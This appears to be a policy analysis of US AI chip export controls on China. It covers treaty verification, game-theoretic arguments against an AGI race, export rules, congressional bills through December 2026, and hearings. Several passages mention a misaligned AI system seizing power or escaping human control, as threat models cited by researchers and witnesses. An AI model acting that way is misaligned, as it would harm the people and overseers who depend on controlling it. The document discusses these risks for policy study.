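For a future treaty, the most important objection is that a ban could leave outsiders unable to count China's chips. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, which then expands its factories. Eventually China can train the most powerful systems on chips that no foreign company has made, sold or shipped.

Suppose China signs a treaty and declares that it has two million AI chips. If all of them came from abroad, inspectors could compare the declaration with TSMC's production records, Nvidia's sales and customs data. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would show up as a discrepancy. If the chips came from Chinese factories, inspectors would have only Chinese records to check against.

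They would still have some other evidence. Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. Chinese chip factories also use foreign machines, so records of machine sales could give a rough upper limit on how many chips the factories can make. That method would fail if China learned to build its own machines, which tighter controls on chip-making equipment might encourage.

The evidence that controls have strengthened Chinese chipmakers is mixed. Abiri reports that Chinese companies responded by stockpiling chips, renting them through the cloud and speeding up their own development. The article also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But Abiri doesn't give the companies' nationalities, and extra research by an American exporter would not give China more chips. Huawei's output is still far too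 small to replace foreign supply.

A bigger problem for the objection is that the Chinese government wants its own chips whatever the US allows, so ending the controls might not preserve a supply that outsiders could count.

Controls might also weaken verification by leading developers to find ways to manage with fewer chips. Abiri argues that shortages pushed Chinese companies towards more efficient methods, and cites DeepSeek's reported training cost of $6 million, compared with about $100 million for American competitors, but concedes that DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher. Developers with plenty of chips also look for more efficient methods, so the controls may have caused only a small part of the improvement. But any method that reduces the compute needed for a dangerous system makes such a system easier to hide from inspectors, whichever country invents the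 method.

Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would limit how long a countable chip supply is useful. If they are right, a policy that kept China's chips visible for another decade would be valuable mainly because it bought time for some other safeguard.

### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work. A country races if its AI policy aims mainly to reach AGI first. Its priorities are then to avoid slowing its own developers and to slow everyone else's.

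Chip controls serve the second priority, but the paper does not discuss them. A government could restrict chip sales while holding its own developers to strict safety rules. It would then be slowing its rival but not racing, as the paper uses the term.

The authors set out their argument as a game between two countries. They start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assume, then change them one at a time:

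| Assumptions | Neither races | One races alone (racer / other) | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 each | 4 / 0 | 2 each |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 each | 4 / 0 | 1 each |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 each | 3 / 0 | 1 each |
| Cooperation has large benefits | 5 each | 3 / 0 | 1 each |

The first set of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

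In the paper's model, the payoff is lower when both countries race because haste makes several disasters more likely. An AI system with the wrong goals could take power, a group in control of AGI could use it to rule everyone else, or a country could start a war to stop its rival from finishing. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

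They lower the payoff for racing alone because the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. A rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. They also raise the payoff when neither country races, because the two could share safety research, agree on rules and reduce the risk of war.

The argument depends mostly on the last change. Until then, a country does at least as well by racing as by holding back, whatever its rival does. The change makes holding back better if the rival is likely enough to do the same. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, a country expects 5p from restraint and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better when p is above one third. The paper warns that only the order of its payoffs matters, so this threshold is just an illustration. But it does not estimate how likely cooperation is, and a government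 that thought cooperation very unlikely could accept the paper's final table and still race.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The answer depends partly on what China is already doing, which Rendall and colleagues examine in their October 2026 paper. They describe three dangers of an AI race: the United States could lose, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether.

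Their account of how a race could lead to war starts with nuclear weapons. Governments might hand more military decisions to AI and leave themselves less time to think in a crisis. They would also find it harder to judge each other's strength, because an AI system's abilities are harder to measure than a stock of missiles, so both sides might expect to win. The paper expresses doubt that either country would readily attack a nuclear power to stop its AI programme, but it points out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

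On China's intentions, they find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and no clear sign in China's public words or actions that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had similarly observed a year earlier that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers were publishing the weights of many leading models.

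This is reasonable evidence against a large public campaign, but weaker against a secret one. Companies can also race without a government plan. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

Abiri seems to disagree with them, writing that Chinese leaders treat AI as a contest for national survival. Both accounts could be right, because a government can want the best chips, the strongest AI companies and a modern army without trying to build a system far more capable than people. American policymakers who confuse these aims may start the race they fear, because Chinese leaders could feel forced to join it.

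Rendall and colleagues mention the chip controls only to judge whether the United States is racing. They take Washington's repeated loosening of the rules, including its approval of H200 sales, as a sign that it has not raced consistently. This implies that strict controls would fit a racing policy, but they don't argue for or against the controls.

### How the race story weakens safety rules at home

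Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri's main American examples come from 2025. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safety, saying its requirements threatened American leadership. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law. OpenAI told the government that state rules could harm both competitiveness and national security.

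China has also relaxed some of its rules. Its 2023 regulations on generative AI dropped a draft requirement for companies to get a licence before releasing any generative AI service. But they kept mandatory security reviews, which delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. So an American company that opposes safety rules because it believes China has none is mistaken.

According to Abiri, giving up safety rules makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules cause serious delays, and getting ahead provides more security than the rules would have. Abiri disputes all three. On one ranking based on users' preferences, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate of the gap also suggests that American leads are short.

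The evidence about delays is less convincing. Abiri notes that the median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This shows that better rules can shorten delays, but a company that faced no review would still move faster.

In arguing that leads do not last, Abiri finds that the chip controls have had "limited effectiveness in maintaining durable advantages". But the article's conclusion calls for stronger safety rules, not for an end to the controls. Elsewhere, Abiri favours registers of compute to help governments monitor AI.

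Someone who fears catastrophe could worry about how politicians win support for the controls. Voters persuaded that losing to China would be the worst possible outcome may also reject any law that slows American companies. But the Biden administration tightened the controls and issued an AI safety order, both in October 2023. The Trump administration cancelled that order in 2025 and announced the H200 sales later that year. Two administrations are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign so far that stricter controls lead to weaker safety rules.

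### Controls as a substitute for racing

Supporters can reply that the controls make it safer for the United States not to race. In the final version of the game, a country that holds back gets nothing if its rival races. Controls would slow the rival and make that outcome less bad, so American officials would need less trust in Beijing before they slowed their own developers. This argument restates Amodei's case for a lead in game-theoretic terms.

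The same advantage makes racing more tempting, because the controls improve the American chances of winning. The controls also make restraint riskier for China, which would have few chips and struggle to catch up if the United States broke its word. The reply therefore works only if the United States actually holds back and China can see that it has, for example because American law limits training.

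Some cooperation could go ahead even without that trust. Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share methods for making AI follow human intentions, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI systems. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States could likewise share safety research with China while still refusing to sell it chips.

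### Leverage and the September 2026 dialogue

Supporters also argue that the controls give the United States something to bargain with, since it could offer chips in return for inspections or a limit on training. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an agreement on AGI would need strong enforcement, and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point. But a country that already withholds its chips cannot threaten to cut them off as punishment.

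Access to chips works as a reward only if China wants them and the United States is willing to sell them. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests it would not give up much for older models, though it might for Blackwells. Many supporters of the controls would refuse to trade Blackwells, since they want to keep the best chips from China permanently. Amodei wants safety talks with the controls kept in place, and he does not propose trading the controls away either.

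On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced that the two governments had agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The United States used the term "super intelligence" for the dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

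The agreement is good evidence against the claim that controls make talks impossible, because Beijing was willing to discuss AI while US controls still kept Chinese companies from legally importing Blackwells.

The agreement is much weaker evidence that the controls led China to negotiate. Washington had relaxed them in January, and the leaders were also negotiating over trade, so Beijing had other reasons to agree. It also doesn't show that China would accept limits on AI, because a government can report an accident without slowing its developers, opening a data centre to inspectors or revealing how many chips it has.

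The rule on remote access, which BIS issued two months later, is a harder test of the fear that controls will prevent an agreement. That fear will be less convincing if China keeps talking while the controls tighten. If China withdraws and blames the rule, critics will have direct evidence for their objection, which they now lack.

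## What the rules and bills say they are for

Officials and members of Congress have to give written reasons for the controls. BIS explains each rule in a preamble published with it, and members explain a bill through its title, its text and the statements they release with it. These documents record which harms officials and members were willing to name, but they do not reveal private motives.

### China's weapons in the October 2022 rule

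When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first controls, it said that China's armed forces were already using advanced computers to make decisions faster, plan operations and jam enemy signals. It also said that weapons designers were using them to improve their calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that the authorities were using AI to track citizens. BIS cited an April 2021 forecast by US intelligence that China would at least double its stock of nuclear weapons within ten years.

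In this account, BIS repeatedly cited weapons of mass destruction, but every example involved China's own arsenal. BIS was concerned about chips because they can be used to simulate a nuclear explosion or a missile's flight. It gave no example of a terrorist group using an AI model to design a weapon, or of an AI system acting against its developer's wishes.

BIS also wrote that the restrictions had to reach civilian buyers because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian research and the arms industry. According to BIS, the policy made it harder to tell which goods would end up in weapons, so a rule that covered only known military buyers would miss some of those goods.

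Surveillance of Chinese citizens fits neither framing well, because it harms people in China without necessarily weakening the United States or causing a catastrophe. BIS took it seriously enough to list human rights among its grounds for refusing most licences.

### Misuse and leadership in the AI Diffusion Rule

By January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was also warning that AI could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) begins by observing that AI models increasingly let ordinary people do work that used to require special training. A model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could give them the steps for making a weapon, then help when something went wrong. BIS cited an April 2024 Department of Homeland Security report, which found that AI might make such weapons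 easier to develop for non-state groups as well as governments. BIS also named cyberattacks and mass surveillance as dangers.

This is the misuse argument from the catastrophic-risk framing, and part of the rule addressed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), describes a new licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies that stored such models overseas would also have had to meet security conditions.

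But the rule exempted models whose weights anyone can download, and any closed model weaker than the best of those. The exemption had a practical reason, since a licence cannot recall a model that its developer has already published. It still left a would-be attacker free to use the most capable open model.

Neither the opening of the preamble nor the announcement lists loss of control among the dangers. The licence requirement would have done little about it, because a developer in California could have trained a model of any size and needed permission only to export it.

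Other parts of the rule were more about American leadership. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States had a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership", and that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the best models in the United States and closely allied countries. American companies with the broadest permission to build data centres abroad would have had to keep at least half of their advanced chips in the United States. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) combined the two aims, saying that American technology should underlie AI use around the world and that adversaries should find it hard to abuse.

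### American superiority in the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave fewer reasons when it opened the way for H200 sales to China. It wrote that the United States needed to maintain its "technological superiority", and that the change was necessary to secure the national security benefits of leading in AI. The rule's preamble does not mention weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, surveillance or loss of control. Military use appears only in the licence conditions, which require exporters to certify that a sale does not break existing military-use rules.

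BIS said those conditions were partly meant to ensure that the computing capabilities of the buyer's country "do not exceed" those of the United States. This is a low bar, since China could have 90% of American computing power and still meet it. The earlier policy, as the Council on Foreign Relations described it, was to keep as large a lead as possible.

BIS also did not address its concerns from 2022. An H200 could help China design a missile no matter how far ahead the United States was. BIS did not argue that China already had enough computing power for such work and that refusing the H200 would therefore not prevent it.

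The table compares the opening explanation of each rule. For the AI Diffusion Rule it also counts the announcement.

| Harm or aim | October 2022 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger armed forces in rival countries | Yes, in China | Yes | Only in the licence conditions |
| Nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Yes, in China's arsenal | Yes, including weapons made by non-experts | No |
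| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | No |
| Mass surveillance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control of AI | No | No | No |
| American leadership in AI | No | Yes | Yes |

The law makes some of these reasons easier for BIS to give than others. BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act, and in 2025 it quoted the act's statement that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology. Because the act concerns goods that leave the country, an export rule could not stop an American company from losing control of its own system. An official who feared this would have little reason to mention it in such a rule. The empty row for loss of control is therefore weak evidence that nobody in government was worried. The absence of references to misuse in January 2026 is more telling, because BIS had included them only a year before.

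### The GAIN AI Act and its removal in 2025

The GAIN AI Act would have made companies that wanted to export advanced AI chips to countries of concern certify that American buyers had priority. BillTrack50's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) gives this as the bill's entire official purpose. The bill addresses a shortage at home, and American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* describes it as an attempt to deal with limited supply and unequal access. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025), sent to Senate leaders, called the bill "pragmatic" and "pro-innovation".

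Opponents, like supporters, argued about how to stay ahead economically. American Action Forum, a think tank, feared that chipmakers would lose profitable foreign markets and that foreign competitors would benefit. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* recommended that Washington keep its lead by expanding clean energy for data centres and attracting AI engineers.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed the bill, and members of both parties supported it. The House version, introduced on 31 October 2025, had one Republican and one Democratic cosponsor, according to AIP's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). A bipartisan group of senators introduced a separate bill a week later. The measure's real chance of becoming law was as part of the defence bill for the 2026 fiscal year. According to Khawam, it passed the Senate, but the final defence bill omitted it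 after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

Eastland says Nvidia led that effort with White House support. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his bill. That figure is his own, and Nvidia had other business in Washington at the time, but nobody seems to dispute that it lobbied hard.

The way Congress finishes a defence bill helped the opponents of GAIN. Each chamber passes its own version, a few leaders and committee chairs negotiate a common text, and both chambers then vote on the whole package. The negotiators can therefore drop a provision that many members like without any of those members voting against it. GAIN's opponents, who had the support of the president's staff, needed to persuade only the negotiators.

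### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* in December 2025, soon after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The bill's official purpose is to require a licence for exporting certain chips. Its full name is more revealing, describing the chips as "Weaponizable Advanced Technology" and the buyers as "High-Risk Actors".

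Khawam gives a detailed account of the version that the committee took up on 21 January 2026. It treats chips differently according to their power:

- **The H200 and similar chips:** The Commerce Department would have to notify two committees, House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, at least 30 days before it approved a licence for a country of concern. In the summer recess the period would be 60 days. Congress could block the sale with a joint resolution, which the president could veto.
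- **More powerful chips, such as the top Blackwells:** The department would have to refuse every licence. The president could not waive the ban, even in an emergency.
- **New chips designed to slip under the limit:** The department would also have to refuse any chip first sold after 1 January 2026 that was powerful enough to need a review. This would stop Nvidia from repeating what it did with the H20.

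The bill would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until the administration sent Congress a plan, called the "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", for keeping the American lead. American cloud companies that met security standards would need fewer licences to use their chips in friendly countries.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Mast, named the harms in two announcements. *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), released in January, connects AI chips with military command, surveillance, cyber operations, nuclear weapons development and autonomous weapons. The committee was concerned about their use against American and allied forces, although several of them could kill a great many people.

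In statements that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had released in December, the sponsors made a similar argument. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to "starve China of the compute they need to compete". Darin LaHood came closest to discussing engineered diseases when he said chips were important to biodefence. But he was arguing that the United States should not give away a useful asset, and none of the sponsors quoted mentioned terrorists building weapons with AI or developers losing control of it.

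### The committee vote of 21 January 2026

The committee approved the bill 42 to 2, with one member voting present. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that the two opponents, Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, did not explain their votes at the meeting.

Mast compared chip sales to arms sales. He said Jensen Huang could sell as many chips as he liked to anyone if they were only for playing war games on an Xbox, but this was about "the future of military warfare". According to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, he also asked why members who agreed that the country was in an AI arms race would not want to know what "the AI arms dealers" were selling to its adversaries.

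Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted stricter limits than those in Mast's bill and had introduced a bill in December to ban H200 sales. He supported Mast's bill as a compromise because it would delay H200 sales, let Congress review them and stop Blackwell sales for at least two years. The Blackwell ban was part of an agreement between the parties.

Khawam reads the ban in that version as having no end date, so calling it a "two-year ban" is slightly misleading. The technical limits that decided which chips it covered would be locked for at least two years, and that period would start only when the administration delivered its strategy. After that, the Commerce Department could raise the limits only if other agencies agreed, it consulted Congress and it found that the change would not harm national security.

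Darrell Issa, the Republican who voted present, objected to Congress's role, telling the committee that "Congress is not a good regulator." He wanted members to review a sale when a company first applied for a licence, so that they would not hold up production at the end. Khawam argues that the informal bargaining that makes reviews of arms sales useful depends on the administration's cooperation, and that the administration might not cooperate under a law that restrains its own policy.

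Republicans were willing to give themselves a chance to block H200 exports, but not to put into law that the president's decision to allow them was dangerous. Gabe Amo, a Democrat, proposed an amendment stating that selling H200s to China endangered national security. The committee rejected it on a party-line vote. Mast said that it disregarded the security conditions in the bill, though he had written days earlier that he would advise Trump against the same sales.

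David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, opposed the bill in public, but Mast said that administration officials had given technical help with the new draft. The committee's announcement presented the bill as writing parts of the January H200 rule into law, although the bill would have cancelled any licences that BIS issued under that rule.

Senators introduced their own version on 30 April with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026). Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had announced it months earlier.

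### Tracking, renting and manufacturing

Mast's bill is about sales that companies report to the government. Three other bills address ways China could get computing power without such a sale. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) summarises all of them.

The Chip Security Act is meant to prevent smuggling. It would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of advanced AI chips that companies send abroad. Eastland writes that the version negotiators settled in December 2026 would allow either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Software that reports a chip's location can reveal that someone has moved it, whereas a company that monitors its inventory may be counting chips that it only believes are still there. How well the Act prevents smuggling could therefore depend heavily on which methods the department accepts.

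The bill's chip tracking is meant to keep chips out of countries such as China. Tracking could also help to verify an agreement on AI safety, but that is not the bill's aim. The bill covers chips sent abroad but not those in American data centres, and the tracking would not show what a chip was computing.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. BIS did much of this by rule in November 2026, but a law would make that rule harder to challenge in court.

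The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales and maintenance of advanced chip-making equipment for China. These restrictions would matter most to ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. US officials would negotiate with the allies for a period, after which the administration would have to apply US controls to the foreign companies itself. The bill is partly an answer to the objection that a ban on Nvidia's chips simply builds up Huawei. Its drawback is that it threatens allied governments with US rules on their own companies.

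| Bill | Harm named by its supporters | Remedy | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers go short of chips while rivals receive them | Exporters certify that American buyers have priority | Removed from the 2026 defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | China gains military and intelligence capabilities, and the United States loses its lead | Congressional review of H200-class sales and a ban on Blackwell-class sales | Cleared for the 2027 defence bill |
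| Chip Security Act | Smugglers move exported chips to China | Location tracking or inventory monitoring | Cleared for the 2027 defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Chinese companies rent chips that they may not buy | New powers for the Commerce Department | Not cleared separately, but AI OVERWATCH has provisions with the same aim |
| MATCH Act | China uses allied countries' machines to make its own advanced chips | Talks with allies, followed by US controls on foreign equipment makers | Cleared for the 2027 defence bill, with a weaker limit on servicing |

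### How three bills reached the 2027 defence bill

The defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year met opposition in Congress over the summer for reasons that had little to do with chips. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June by 18 votes to nine, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Senate Democrats blocked debate on 14 July, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House narrowly passed its version eight days later, by 219 votes to 206.

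The chip measures gained support in November, when Huang briefly lost his job in the scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said on 12 November that a consensus was developing in favour of limits. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, also supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

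House and Senate leaders agreed to attach the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person who had to consent, and he did so on 3 December. Eastland attributes this account to people familiar with the private talks, who also said the bills had changed very little.

A draft of AI OVERWATCH that circulated in November would have permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips to China, but the December version would ban them for at least 18 months. If that period starts when the bill becomes law, it could end in the middle of 2028, about half a year before Trump leaves office. The ban in the January version was more likely to outlast his presidency. In a concession to chip equipment makers, the MATCH Act would no longer stop them from servicing restricted machines in China, although they would need American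 permission.

The three bills got through the same kind of private negotiations that removed GAIN a year earlier. Nvidia's disgrace is the obvious difference and probably explains much of the timing. The leaders of both parties in the House had also publicly endorsed restrictions, which would have made it harder for the White House to have them quietly removed. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, so the strictest part of AI OVERWATCH would hold him to his own position, whereas GAIN would have put a new condition on sales that his administration wanted to allow.

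The measures were not yet law in early December. Negotiators expected to publish the final defence bill within days. Both chambers then had to pass it and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so the measures had a good chance of becoming law. The president could have blocked the chip provisions only by vetoing the whole bill.

### Where catastrophic risk appears instead

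Most bills in Congress about dangerous AI focus on developers. Lau and colleagues describe one example, the FRONTIER Act, which Democrat Lori Trahan wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte. Trahan has been revising it to require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new ones. Those rules would apply to an American company even if it sold nothing to China.

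In November, House members from both parties also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They want to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, and plan to help Congress respond when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it. The House's defence bill contains a programme for the Defense Department to record and investigate failures and vulnerabilities in its own AI systems.

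Some of the people who work on these measures also support chip controls. BillTrack50 (2025) lists Obernolte and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican co-chair of the new caucus, as cosponsors of AI OVERWATCH. They have supported a chip bill to keep China behind and other work to make AI safer, without having to combine the two arguments in one text.

Part of the reason is probably how Congress divides its work. The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking Committees handle export controls, and a bill that goes through them has to be about foreign buyers. Such a bill has no obvious place for the fear that an American company will lose control of its own AI system. Misuse would fit more easily, as BIS showed in the AI Diffusion Rule, but the threat from China's army gave the sponsors of AI OVERWATCH a simpler argument that was also more likely to keep Republicans and Democrats together.

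### What the Democratic majorities may change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. When the new Congress meets in January, they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Republicans have 173 House seats, and a few House results were still open at the start of December. Jeffries is set to become Speaker.

Democrats could try to ban H200 sales altogether. Meeks already has a bill to do this, and Democrats lost the vote on Amo's amendment only because Republicans had the majority on the committee. But Trump could veto a ban. If everyone voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and between 28 and 31 House Republicans, depending on who won the undecided seats. The same numbers apply to a resolution against a single sale under AI OVERWATCH. Many Republicans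 dislike these sales, but voting to override their own president is much harder than voting for a bill in committee.

Democrats also disagree among themselves. Senator Maria Cantwell warned in 2025 that severe worldwide restrictions would cede ground to China. She has since joined Warren and three other Democratic senators in saying that Americans deserve to know why Trump intervened to restore Huang to his post. She can want the administration's dealings with Nvidia investigated without supporting a wider ban.

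Investigations are the more certain change, because a majority can issue subpoenas without the president's consent. Schumer has promised to examine the administration and Nvidia's leadership. House Democrats are already asking whether Nvidia holdings connected with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions. If AI OVERWATCH becomes law, two Democratic-led committees will also receive notice of each proposed H200 sale, and Democrats could make those sales embarrassing even when they can't stop them.

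The majorities may help pass laws about catastrophic risk more than they help pass chip controls. Trahan may go ahead with her revised bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Some outside groups want to give the government the power to halt the release of AI models that could cause a catastrophe. Trump could veto these bills too.

Jeffries has not ruled out a select committee on AI, which could consider chip exports and American developers' safety practices together. Some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it because they do not want to lose their jurisdiction over AI.

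## What members and witnesses argue in hearings

Speakers at hearings about chips have mostly discussed exports to China separately from AI safety at American developers. Unlike BIS when it writes an export rule, a senator at a hearing has no legal reason to leave out loss of control, so its absence from a hearing is better evidence of what people care about than its absence from a rule. This evidence is still imperfect because a committee's leaders choose the topic and most of the witnesses.

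### Weapons and leadership in January 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party" on 14 January 2026, a week before it approved the AI OVERWATCH Act. All three witnesses defended the chip controls. Two had been deputy national security advisers, one under Trump and one under Biden, and the third was an economist at a conservative think tank.

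Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, began with the military argument that a country with dominant AI could be the first to see, decide and strike (*Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026). He also feared that Chinese cloud companies would take over markets that American companies now dominate. He called DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent contractors for the Chinese military but cited no contracts.

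In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Matt Pottinger (2026) compared H200 sales to helping China's biological warfare programme or showing Beijing how to paralyse American power grids. He listed ten military uses the chips would improve, including nuclear weapons, biowarfare and cyberattacks. Such weapons could cause mass harm, but his argument belongs with the competitiveness framing, as the October 2022 rule does, because the danger he described comes from the Chinese state.

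Pottinger did not say how many chips any of these uses would need, or how much an H200 would add to what Huawei's chips can already do. He had much better evidence that China is short of chips. At a Tsinghua University conference four days earlier, Alibaba's Lin Junyang had said the compute gap left at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years. Tang Jie, chief scientist at the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, thought the gap might be widening. Pottinger also cited nearly $70 billion in chip subsidies that Beijing had set aside in December 2025. He took the subsidies as a sign of desperation, but they are also a reason to expect China to make more chips eventually.

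In answer to questions, Pottinger said that China's policy of military-civil fusion made it impossible to separate civilian from military computing, according to IANS's *US AI chip exports seen as tipping point in power race*. Taken strictly, that would rule out selling China any useful computer, but he asked Congress only to reverse the H200 decision, close the loopholes and press allies to match American limits on chip-making equipment. He said he was happy to let China's rulers spend hundreds of billions "only to stay in second place" if they wanted to. Critics who think the controls harden the rivalry could cite that remark as evidence.

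In *Written Statement of Jon Finer* (2026), Finer described the same harm more mildly. He warned of "rapid Chinese economic and military advances", but said he was not calling for zero-sum competition or for ignoring global problems that need cooperation. He did not say whether AI safety was one of those problems.

Finer said that during his time in government, Chinese officials gradually moved American technology restrictions from a secondary complaint to the top of their list, alongside Taiwan. He took this as perhaps the best sign that the controls were working. The shift also supports the worry that controls make an agreement on AI harder to reach, because a safety proposal from Washington now has to compete for attention with one of Beijing's main grievances.

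The Biden administration had refused to bargain over the controls in trade disputes, and Finer urged Congress to reject any such bargain. He was talking about trade, but the same principle, if applied everywhere, would also rule out offering chips in return for limits on AI development.

Oren Cass, an economist at American Compass, opened by quoting the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which calls denying adversaries advanced compute a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". He accused the administration of abandoning that policy. Much of his case rested on familiar premises, including a fivefold American advantage in compute and a shortage of chips in the United States. But he also blamed executives who "prioritize short-term profit over the national interest", a complaint that does not depend on what AI can do.

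Mast, Pottinger, Finer and Cass did not mention AI systems escaping control in their opening statements. A word search of the complete statements also found no use of "safety", "catastrophe" or "superintelligence". The search did not cover the questions that followed.

Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the House select committee on 16 April that selling China the best AI chips was "the modern equivalent of selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). He wanted the United States to maintain its export controls and close the loopholes so that it would not "arm the enemy".

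The comparison is apt in one respect, because a rocket that can carry astronauts can also carry a warhead, just as a company's chips can serve an army. But people who fear loss of control think the winner of an AI race could see its own AI turn on it, a danger nobody expected from an American moon rocket.

### Loss of control at the June 2025 hearing

The best counter-example comes from an earlier hearing of the same select committee, on 25 June 2025. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* and described it as people fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control" (official transcript, House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). A few sentences later, he warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI.

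The film is about machines that obey nobody, while the warning is about machines that serve Beijing. Krishnamoorthi was preparing a bill to address the first danger. The AGI Safety Act would require AGI to follow human values and the laws that apply to people. He said that American and Chinese AI alike "should not be released until we know it is safe". This is a catastrophic-risk argument because it applies to any developer, but he made no proposal about chips in his opening statement.

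John Moolenaar, the Republican chair, promoted the Chip Security Act as a response to smuggling and to the Chinese Communist Party's use of American technology. One of the committee's two leaders raised loss of control and the other raised chip tracking within minutes of each other, but neither connected the two issues.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first was the usual contest for economic, military and political advantage. He described the second, a race to superintelligence, as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system.

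In the first race, Beall wanted to stop the Chinese military from buying, stealing or downloading American technology, and he cited about $2 billion worth of smuggled chips. For the second, he asked Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI systems for loss of control and for use as weapons. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he would also consider narrow talks with China, provided both sides could verify any agreement.

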